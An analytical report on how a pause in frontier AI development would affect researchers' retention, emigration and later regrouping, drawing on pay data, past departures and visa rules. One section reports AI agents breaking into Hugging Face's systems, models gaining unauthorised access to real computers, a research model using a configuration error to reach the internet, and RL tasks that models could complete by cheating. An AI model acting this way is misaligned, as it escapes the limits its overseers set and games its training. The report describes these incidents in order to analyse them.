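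*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking academic publications to US employment records. Among scientists who publish, the top 1% in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. As the gap grew, researchers increasingly moved to large, established companies. A university would therefore struggle to hire leading staff away from a paused company. The figures are less useful for predicting moves to a rival company, which could pay as much as the current employer. They also depend on publication records, so they probably miss many engineers at frontier AI developers.

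Developers pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest over several years, and employees who leave lose the shares that haven't vested. Zero G Talent, a recruitment blog and a weak source, puts OpenAI's share awards in late 2025 at an average of $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees. A typical engineer probably received less, because a few very large awards can raise the average considerably. Losing unvested shares makes leaving expensive, but a rival can offer its own shares to replace them.

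Cat Wu, who led product for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, left for OpenAI in November 2026. Dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (2026) calls the timing odd, because Anthropic was about to list on the stock market and its employees expected to cash in many of their shares. The move may have cost her less than it appears, since people who leave a company usually keep their vested shares. A listing could also make it easier to leave, because staff who have sold their shares no longer have to wait for the money.

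Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that, besides pay, leading researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google brought him back in a deal that cost about $2.7 billion. Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google for Anthropic the same week. Google has plenty of money and chips, so these are not always enough to keep researchers, although two such famous people may not be typical.

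Axios reports that some researchers also think they have only a few years to earn this much, because AI systems may eventually do more of their work. A researcher who believes this would be reluctant to spend one of those years waiting at a company whose shares were falling. They might feel differently if every company had paused, since that would also delay the automation of their work.

Belief in a company's mission may matter most during a pause, when staff are being asked to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly expressed concern that newcomers are joining for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, recent recruits at a company that grew quickly just before a pause would be less willing to wait than its early staff.

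### What did OpenAI and Anthropic stop in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then examined its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. Both companies suspended some of their work, including parts of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

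The table covers these suspensions and one that Anthropic began in April. Its sources are Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and press reports on the September pause.

| Company and start | What stopped | How long | What staff did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
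| Anthropic, April | Most new product features, and changes to RL tasks | About a month for the RL tasks; until early summer for most reassigned teams | Security, reliability, privacy and safeguards |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and riskier RL | Several weeks for most of the RL; some still paused on 31 August | Built monitoring and stronger barriers around the models |
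| OpenAI, after the July incident | RL on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations and security |
| OpenAI, 20 September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Tested and repaired its defences |

Anthropic's biggest transfer of staff came before the July incidents, in early April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from RL or from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its former work. Staff may not have known when they would return, but they knew what they had to do first, unlike the influenza researchers who were waiting for a new government policy.

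Anthropic also found useful work for staff whose projects had stopped. When it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month, it asked their builders to test and fix them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some that a model could complete by cheating. Testing and fixing tasks was probably less exciting than building new ones, but it used the same skills and left the builders with better tasks when the freeze ended.

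OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so some researchers waited longer than others. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.) Researchers working on Astra, the model that OpenAI later judged capable of critical cyberattacks, still had many experiments on hold in mid-August.

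The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed its internal use of frontier models the same day. Engineers who relied on those models to write code would have had to use weaker ones until then, so this kind of pause can slow even the work that is allowed to continue.

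### Did departures follow?

Neither company has published staff numbers that would show whether more people left after the pauses than before. Several people left OpenAI, but nothing indicates that they wanted to resume paused work elsewhere.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, the day training resumed. The company said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They dispute this, and say they had spent their last months at OpenAI pressing for more cooperation between companies on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On either account, they did not leave because they were impatient to train models.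 The dismissals could still make other safety researchers less willing to stay, and a developer would particularly need them during a pause.

Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, announced that he would leave on 15 November to start something new. India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) lists several other senior managers who had recently left or become advisers, and reports that David Robinson, a safety lead, had resigned. It doesn't connect any of these changes with the pauses. Shazeer and Jumper had changed employers the month before the Hugging Face incident, so some prominent staff would probably have left even without the pauses.

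The pauses were also too short to show whether most people would lose patience and leave. Many engineers need more than two weeks to interview for a job, negotiate an offer and give notice. Anthropic's reassignment lasted longer, and the company does not report losing people because of it, but it would have little reason to disclose such losses.

A company can also break up a team without losing anyone. Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI had closed its robotics unit, moving the robotics researchers to the main research group and the hardware and applied robotics specialists to the product division. The change was unrelated to a pause, and the company said it would continue working on robots. But a developer that split up its training team this way during a pause would have to reassemble it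 afterwards.

### Could a whole team leave together?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He was back in charge less than a week after his dismissal.

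The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had extensive rights to its technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Once most of their colleagues had signed, some people may have found it awkward to refuse. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so we don't know how many would have left.

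Altman still runs OpenAI, but several other leaders of that team have since left. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had supported the dismissal and then signed the letter, left to found Safe Superintelligence. Axios reports that the company's chief executive left for Meta in 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Lilian Weng left OpenAI to help start it. In 2026 Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

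Almost everyone at OpenAI was willing to act together for a few days when they had a clear demand and somewhere else to work. That is poor evidence that they would have waited together for a year, but it suggests that a rival with enough spare chips could try to recruit a paused company's whole training team, which would preserve more of the team's value than hiring its members one at a time.

### If one company pauses alone

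When a single company pauses, every other developer can hire its staff and offer them the work they had to stop. An engineer in California can usually start at a rival as soon as she leaves, because state law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. Her former employer can sue if she takes secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly extracting confidential information from job applicants, but more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI.

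The paused company's shares would probably lose value too, since investors would expect its rivals to overtake it. That would change the choice facing a hypothetical engineer who earns a salary of $500,000 and has shares worth $1 million vesting each year. A rival offers her the same salary and a fixed number of its own shares, currently worth $1.2 million a year.

| Situation | Staying, per year | Moving, per year | Gain from moving |
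|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $1.5 million | $1.7 million | $200,000 |
| Only her employer pauses, and its shares fall by 40% | $1.1 million | $1.7 million | $600,000 |
| Both companies pause, and both share prices fall by 40% | $1.1 million | $1.22 million | $120,000 |

Without a pause, she might give up $200,000 a year to stay with colleagues she likes. If only her employer pauses, she would give up three times as much by staying, and she would also lose her work. If both companies pause, she would gain less by moving than she would without a pause. The 40% fall is arbitrary, but the three cases would rank the same for any fall that hit both companies equally.

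Early departures could also lead to more departures. If the best-known researchers left first, investors would value the shares even lower and the remaining staff would have fewer good colleagues to stay for. The company could give staff more shares to make up for the lower price, diluting existing shareholders, but it would be competing for researchers with companies whose prospects had just improved.

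The main argument that frontier AI staff would stay is that many of them want AI development to slow down. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination on the speed of development. An employee who thinks her industry is moving too fast might be proud to work for the company that stopped, and less willing to join one that hadn't. If only one company paused, it might even attract like-minded people from its rivals.

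Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies already fear losing staff who come to see them as "the bad guys". If so, a company could lose people by refusing to pause. Wiblin wants employees to put more pressure on their employers, so he has a reason to stress how well it works, but the OpenAI revolt shows that staff can overturn a board's decision.

The letter is limited evidence of whether staff would stay if their company paused alone. Its signatories asked for a coordinated slowdown, and a person could want every company to slow down together but think it pointless for their own to stop alone. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a better-paid job would be. We would also need to know how many signatories train large models, because a company could keep all its safety researchers and still be unable to restart its largest training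 runs.

Anthropic has become less willing to promise to pause alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, had committed it to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge, and under the new version it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence on safety. The old policy had already allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments.

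Those reasons concern safety rather than recruitment, but departures would strengthen them, because a rival that hired the paused company's engineers would gain their knowledge as well as the time. Anthropic stopped some of its work in the summer, after changing the policy, so the change doesn't rule out short, partial pauses that leave most staff with plenty to do.

### If every company in one country pauses

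If all American developers had to stop frontier training, an engineer could no longer resume it by joining another company in San Francisco, but she could still change employers. Companies would keep competing to improve and sell their existing models, perhaps harder than before, and would want to hire one another's best engineers for this work. These moves would break up training teams, but their members would remain nearby and could later be rehired without moving to another country.

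The companies couldn't simply agree not to recruit one another's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over promises not to approach one another's employees. Anthropic has called for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing, and a government that wanted companies to keep their teams together might have to explicitly exempt them from competition law. Such an exemption would be hard on employees, who would lose both their work and much of their bargaining power.

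During a national pause, only foreign developers could offer frontier training work. ByteDance and Tencent have already hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì*. For staff who did not want to move abroad, employers in other industries would matter more. In the invented example, a trading firm's offer of $1.3 million a year in cash would be worth $200,000 less than staying if it came before the pause, but $200,000 more if it came during the pause. A pause could therefore reduce moves between AI companies and still increase the number of people leaving AI.

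Share prices would depend partly on how quickly foreign rivals caught up and on whether the companies could cover their costs by selling their existing products. According to Sostav, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but still had substantial operating losses. A pause would save it the cost of large training runs. But OpenAI also aims to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to India TV, and it would presumably still have to pay for whatever it had already ordered. If customers didn't use enough of that capacity, OpenAI might have to cut staff. Its guarantee of salaries would then be worth less than one from Google, which can draw on its advertising profits.

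### If all the leading countries pause

If governments enforced a worldwide pause, no employer could legally offer frontier training. Staff would have less reason to move to another developer, and those who had asked for coordination would have got it. The main competitors for staff would be companies outside AI and universities, where the most successful researchers would earn far less. But universities would be a little more attractive than they are now, because researchers moving there would no longer be giving up access to enormous training runs.

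Employers might become less interested in keeping people during a pause. At present, a company that loses its training team falls behind. If nobody could train a larger model for five years, an expensive team would be useful mainly as preparation for the end of the pause. A company would keep its training staff if it expected the pause to end soon, so that it could restart before its rivals, but it might dismiss most of them if it expected the pause to last. The industry could therefore lose a large part of its workforce to layoffs even if few people resigned.

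Whether researchers stayed would therefore depend a great deal on what governments allowed. If governments limited only the computing used in a single training run, many researchers would find enough interesting work on smaller models, at least for a while. But if those models kept improving, they might become as dangerous as the ones the limit was meant to prevent, and governments might then have to restrict the research too. A mathematician who enjoys finding better training methods would lose her work under the stricter rule, even though she had never needed the largest computers.

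Companies could also let staff publish more of the permitted research. Many would enjoy this, but it would make them easier for other employers to recruit. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect may be smaller for people who already work at such a firm, but engineers known only to their colleagues have more to gain from a published paper than famous researchers do.

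### What would pause proposals do with researchers?

The best-known proposal for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published in March 2023. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies and outside experts were to use that time to write shared safety rules, while researchers concentrated on making existing systems safer and more reliable. In effect, researchers would change subject but keep the same employer. The letter did not discuss who would pay people whose skills were of little use for safety research, or how a company would keep those who preferred other work, perhaps because six months seemed too short for either to matter.

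A 2025 draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, goes further. It would restrict research on better training methods as well as large training runs. Researchers who now do that work would have to change subject or leave the field. Their dispersal could help those who want a long halt, because it would make a secret restart harder.

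Wiblin describes a more limited measure, a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in late 2026. To stop training, the US Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe and that no lesser measure would be enough. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin objects that this would make dangerous training very hard to stop.

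For staff, a 45-day order would be more like the pauses of 2026 than any of the longer halts, and few would resign over the first one. The government would have to explain how a particular model could cause a catastrophe, so it would probably stop one company while its rivals kept working. Researchers at that company could face a new deadline every six or seven weeks, with recruiters calling them before each one.

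## Would AI researchers move abroad during a pause?

If only American developers had to pause, researchers who wanted to continue frontier training would need a foreign employer. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted a brain drain of the least safety-conscious researchers to countries without a pause. Some of them could work for a foreign laboratory from home. Belrose also expected other governments to invest more in AI to get ahead, and illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to use computers abroad. As a result, Belrose expected AI to keep advancing under less careful developers.

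Belrose assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out, because each government could gain a great deal by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had already made a similar point in April 2023, telling a US Senate hearing that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible", according to Fox News' *AI pause cedes power to China, harms development of 'democratic' AI*. Another witness, Josh Lospinoso, said America's adversaries would simply continue. These warnings don't show that researchers would emigrate, because foreign developers could catch up even if nobody moved.

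A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* called the argument a straw man, because a national pause could be a stop-gap while governments negotiated stronger international rules. Few people would emigrate over a pause of a few months. But if the talks failed, the stop-gap would become the pause that Belrose described. David Manheim, who also took part in the 2023 debate, proposed a regulator for the most powerful models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* says his plan would restrict chip exports only to countries that didn't cooperate, which would leave anyone who moved there short of computing power.

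ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. It puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American advances. These estimates are rough, because they convert a difference in computing power into months of progress. One way Chinese companies learn is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Engineers who moved to China could make up for some of the lost copying, so this argument is weaker if many people emigrate.

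### How many have stayed in the United States?

Belrose gave no figures for how many researchers would move. The best evidence on how willing they have been to leave comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The study started with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 59% of whom worked at US institutions.

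Only 31% of the US-based researchers had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned theirs in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe. The country of someone's first degree is only a rough guide to where they were born, but a large share of America's leading AI researchers evidently came from abroad.

Exactly 100 people in the sample had studied in China and were working at US institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those 100 people were in late 2025.

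| Where they worked in late 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| US companies | 41 |
| US universities, as professors | 40 |
| US universities, as doctoral students or postdocs | 6 |
| China | 10 |
| Other countries | 3 |

Of the 100 researchers, 87 had stayed through six years of visa delays, a pandemic and official suspicion of Chinese scientists. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of leaving for researchers like these could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. The sample also consists of published authors, 40 of whom are now professors, so it may not represent the engineers who run large training jobs.

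The ten who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Even a low emigration rate can matter if the few who leave can build a rival company.

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed a much larger group, people who earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019 and continued to publish. About 10% had left the country within five years of graduating and 25% within 15 years. Among those who wrote their theses on AI, between 20% and 30% had left within 15 years. Of the most recent graduates who left, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe.

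Unlike the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, the graduates who left the United States, many of them probably foreign citizens, had slightly weaker records than those who stayed. Companies' patents cited the stayers' early papers about 10% more often. The best graduates may have received the best American offers, or working in the United States may have made those who stayed more productive.

America has had more trouble attracting new people. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the US share of sampled NeurIPS authors fell from 59% to 42%, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. A Hoover Institution study cited in Semafor's *Reports* (2025) found that more than half of the researchers named on papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek had never left China to study or work. Chinese developers can therefore find good researchers even if no pause drives them out of America. Tech.co's *US Is Starting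 to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* says that as many leading AI workers now leave the United States as arrive, but its figures come from a data vendor and leave out China.

All these people chose to stay while the United States offered the best opportunities to do frontier research. A pause would remove that attraction for anyone who trains the largest models. The retention figures show that researchers in the United States don't leave easily, but the figures probably underestimate how many would leave during a pause.

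### What would a researcher need in order to move?

For *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 AI researchers in autumn 2019, about 17% of those contacted. When asked what mattered in a decision to move abroad, the researchers most often chose professional opportunities (91%). Lifestyle and culture were chosen by 79%, the political climate by 66%, and personal relationships in the new country by 60%. Just under half chose ease of immigration.

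Of the respondents living in the United States, 63% said there was at least one country to which they had more than a 25% chance of moving within three years. If they had judged their chances correctly, at least 16% of all the US respondents should have left by 2022. In the Carnegie sample, 13% had left after six years. The two groups differ and the pandemic closed borders, but the comparison is a reason to discount what researchers say about moving. People who were thinking of moving may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

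A suitable job would have to come with enough advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk, leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so a Chinese company with the same number of researchers would have about 6% as much per researcher. During an American pause, that could still be more than a researcher could use for frontier training at home, but if many researchers moved, each would have less.

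Foreign citizens can usually go home without a visa, though their partners and children may need one. Others need permission to work abroad. Language and family also narrow the choice. In the 2019 survey, 53% of respondents who had taken their first degree in China saw a substantial chance of moving there, but few of the others found it appealing. An American with children at school might consider moving to London but not to Shenzhen.

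American visa rules could push some researchers abroad and discourage others from leaving. Many foreign engineers have an H-1B, a visa tied to a job. If they lose the job, they usually have 60 days to find another employer, change their status or leave. Layoffs during a pause could therefore force out some people who would rather stay. In September 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. The fee could discourage visa holders from going abroad for a year or two, since an employer might have to pay it to bring them back.

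### How do governments limit movement?

China restricts foreign travel by some AI staff. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that certain people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that officials had begun to require approval for some executives' spouses and children too. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules cover.

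Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow the Chinese authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the law on importing or exporting technology (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

These limits would keep staff in the country if China paused. If the United States paused alone, the limits could also discourage Chinese researchers in America from going home, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* suggests. Someone who planned to work in Beijing until the pause ended might be unable to return to California. Yet the Chinese government wants to recruit people from abroad. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that the government had attracted some AI researchers to China through the Thousand Talents Program and coerced others through Operation Fox Hunt.

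American law mostly limits what people may take with them. An engineer can use her general skills at a foreign company, but not her former employer's code or secret methods. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Export rules can also treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. These laws would be hard to enforce against an engineer who had settled in China, and it would be even harder to prove that she was using a secret she had memorised.

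In October 2022 the government also barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. A similar rule for frontier AI training could cover Americans who worked remotely for foreign laboratories. Without such a rule, remote work might be more common than emigration, just as American stem-cell researchers found it easier to collaborate with researchers abroad than to move there.

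### Where could they go?

The table compares five possible destinations. The survey figures are from Zwetsloot and colleagues, so they predate the current generation of AI companies.

| Destination | Employers and computing power | Appeal to researchers elsewhere, 2019 | Residents who called visas a serious problem for AI research, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several strong developers, with about a sixteenth of the computing power of leading American ones | Mainly people who had studied there | 10–18% |
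| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company | 35% saw more than a 25% chance of moving there | 44% |
| European Union | Mistral in France, with far less money than American rivals | 16% for France | 10–18% in France and Germany |
| Canada | Cohere, also much smaller than American rivals | 28% | 29% |
| Gulf states | New data centres and state-backed developers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Not reported | Not reported |

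China has the strongest independent developers outside the United States, but it is the hardest place for most foreigners to settle in and possibly to leave. Britain is easier for English speakers, and many researchers already find it attractive. However, an American pause might apply to everything American companies do worldwide, in which case researchers could not avoid it by moving to Google DeepMind in London. If the pause applied only to training on American soil, London could quickly gain many researchers.

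Mistral and Cohere could hire some of the people who left, but probably not thousands. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) shows that Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had each raised about $1 billion or less over the previous year, while OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $11 billion. Investors might give foreign companies much more during an American pause, since those companies would have a chance to lead.

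The Gulf states have money and are building data centres. David Bellamy of the UAE-supported Institute of Foundation Models told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is his own estimate, made while arguing against an industry-wide freeze. But Gulf developers depend on American chips, so the US government could stop them from expanding if it wanted the pause to hold.

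Foreign developers could also rent chips from American cloud companies, and many of those chips might be available during a pause. A rule that stopped American developers from training but left the rental market open would therefore help foreign rivals hire the American developers' staff.

### Could a whole company leave?

Leaving would be much harder for a company than for its employees. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing powers to stop a company from leaving. The company would have to move its staff, money, chips and intellectual property, including its models. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export, which the government can forbid. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, also lets the president block transactions with foreigners if he declares an unusual and extraordinary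 threat from abroad.

The company could not easily leave in secret either. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need millions. It could abandon its American chips and buy more, but under pressure from Washington, manufacturers that use American equipment or software might refuse to supply it. Banks that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would also have to avoid the company.

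In the discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why a government that allowed chip sales to China would stop a company from moving. The author replied that chip sales still earn money for American companies, whereas a departing developer would take its profits with it. Another commenter doubted that export rules currently covered AI models. If the president had to extend the rules first, a company that moved before he did so would have a better chance of getting out, though hundreds of people would have to keep the plan secret.

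The author accepted that individual employees could probably move abroad, and a commenter noted that former Meta and Google DeepMind staff had founded Mistral and made up much of its workforce. The author still thought that people who left without their employer's models, money or chips couldn't keep up with American companies. That is plausible in normal times, but during an American pause those companies would not be advancing.

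A developer could also transfer people gradually to its offices in London or Toronto, which would keep a team together better than individual departures would. But the company would remain American, so a broadly written pause would still cover its foreign offices, and the government would probably notice if most of the company's training staff moved abroad.

### If the pause is international

Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, has proposed a freeze that the United States and China would negotiate. If both countries joined, researchers could not legally continue frontier training in either of the two countries most likely to employ them, though they might still move between them for other work.

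China may not agree to a pause. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". Gao does not decide government policy, but his remarks make an American pause without China look more likely than a joint one.

Even after a joint agreement, a smaller country could stay out and offer jobs to researchers from both sides. It would gain little from them if the participants also stopped supplying it with chips, as Manheim's proposal implies. Withholding chips would become less effective over time. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion when the pause began would cost about $60 million ten years later. Many more countries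 could then afford to employ the researchers who had left.

An international pause would reduce emigration most in its first years. Later it would need tighter limits on chips, or on the research itself, to reduce emigration as much.

### How could we tell that emigration had begun?

Some researchers leave every year, so a few well-known departures wouldn't show that a pause had caused a brain drain. Suppose a company had 1,000 researchers, 270 of whom had studied in China. At the rate in the Carnegie sample, four or five of them would move to China in a normal year. If a pause tripled that rate, 13 or 14 would move. A change in visa rules could easily cause the same increase, so we would have to compare the company's staff with similar engineers whom the pause did not affect.

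The addresses listed on papers would be a slow and incomplete guide to researchers' moves, because frontier developers publish little of their work. Online professional profiles, visa records and foreign companies' hiring announcements would show moves sooner. People who wanted the pause to hold would have most reason to worry if several members of the same training team joined one foreign developer that was also acquiring a large number of chips, and less reason if ten researchers scattered to different universities.

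Remote work would be the hardest to detect. An engineer who joined a foreign laboratory from her home in Seattle wouldn't appear in any count of emigrants, and her new job might be recorded only on her employer's payroll.

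## How quickly could frontier AI teams regroup?

When a pause ended, a frontier AI developer would have to rehire or replace the people who had left and recover the tacit knowledge needed for a very large training run. It would also have to catch up with changes elsewhere, such as a rival's better training methods or a new generation of chips.

These three processes can happen at the same time, because engineers can practise old skills while the company recruits more. A company that had finished rehiring and relearning would have regrouped, but it might still be a year behind a rival that never paused.

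### How long did recently built teams take?

Meta Superintelligence Labs gives some idea of how long hiring and learning take together. Mark Zuckerberg announced the lab in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026), and it released its first model, Muse Spark, about ten months later, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that staff felt "whiplashed" as Zuckerberg and Wang rebuilt the company's AI team. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that nine months of work on pretraining let the company match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. It also admits that Muse Spark had gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks.

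Meta came much closer to the best models with Muse Wonder Full. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) dates the release to 12 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*, the model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded in February 2025, released its first general model, Inkling, about 17 months later, in July 2026. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company did not claim Inkling was the strongest model available. The machine-learning writer Raschka found that Inkling beat GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on some tests but trailed it on coding.

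Elon Musk launched xAI in March 2023. Its first model, Grok 1, was well behind the leaders. In February 2025, Grok 3 briefly topped the Arena ranking, in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

| Team | Start | First large model | Close to the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | April 2026 (about 10 months) | October 2026 (about 16 months) |
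| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | July 2026 (17 months) | Not with its first model |
| xAI | March 2023 | November 2023 (8 months) | February 2025 (23 months) |

These are best cases for a company restarting after a long pause. The recruits came from laboratories that were still training large models, so many had done the work weeks earlier and knew the latest methods. After a worldwide pause of several years, nobody would have recent practice, and every developer would try to hire the same people at once. The table also leaves out start-ups that never produced a good model.

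Meta's team also had a launch to work towards. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, one of the team's prominent recruits, delayed his departure until the company had launched the Muse models. A paused company could not offer its researchers a launch date until it knew when the pause would end.

A paused company would have one advantage over these teams, because it would still have its own code, data and probably chips. Murati's engineers had to leave OpenAI's code behind. The build times are therefore most useful as a guide for a company that has lost much of its team, and they probably overstate how long a company that has kept its team would need.

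Rehiring is likely to be the quickest of the three tasks if there is money. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That figure includes salespeople and lawyers, and Anthropic was offering equity in a company whose revenue was growing extremely fast. Edinburgh's AI department could also hire quickly once the Alvey money came, but it had waited most of a decade for it.

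### How quickly do skills disappear?

A simple model shows why a company can keep most of its staff and still lose something it needs. Suppose people leave at a constant yearly rate *h*, so that after *t* years:

*share of staff remaining = exp(−h × t)*

If *h* is 0.6, about 5% of the remaining staff leave each month, and 55% of the original team is still there after a year.

Now suppose a large training run depends on 20 skills, each held by three people. If those people decide independently whether to leave, the chance of losing all three holders of a given skill is 0.45³, or about 9%. The chance that all 20 skills remain is then 0.91²⁰, or about 15%. With five holders of each skill, it rises to 69%.

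| Yearly departure rate | Length of pause | Staff remaining | All 20 skills survive, three holders each | All 20 skills survive, five holders each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 year | 86% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.15 | 5 years | 47% | 4% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 1 year | 55% | 15% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 2 years | 30% | Under 0.1% | 3% |

All the inputs are invented, because developers don't publish their departure rates and nobody has listed the essential skills. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Training a fourth and fifth person in each skill before a pause would protect a company considerably, and over five years a company would probably lose some expertise even if turnover were low.

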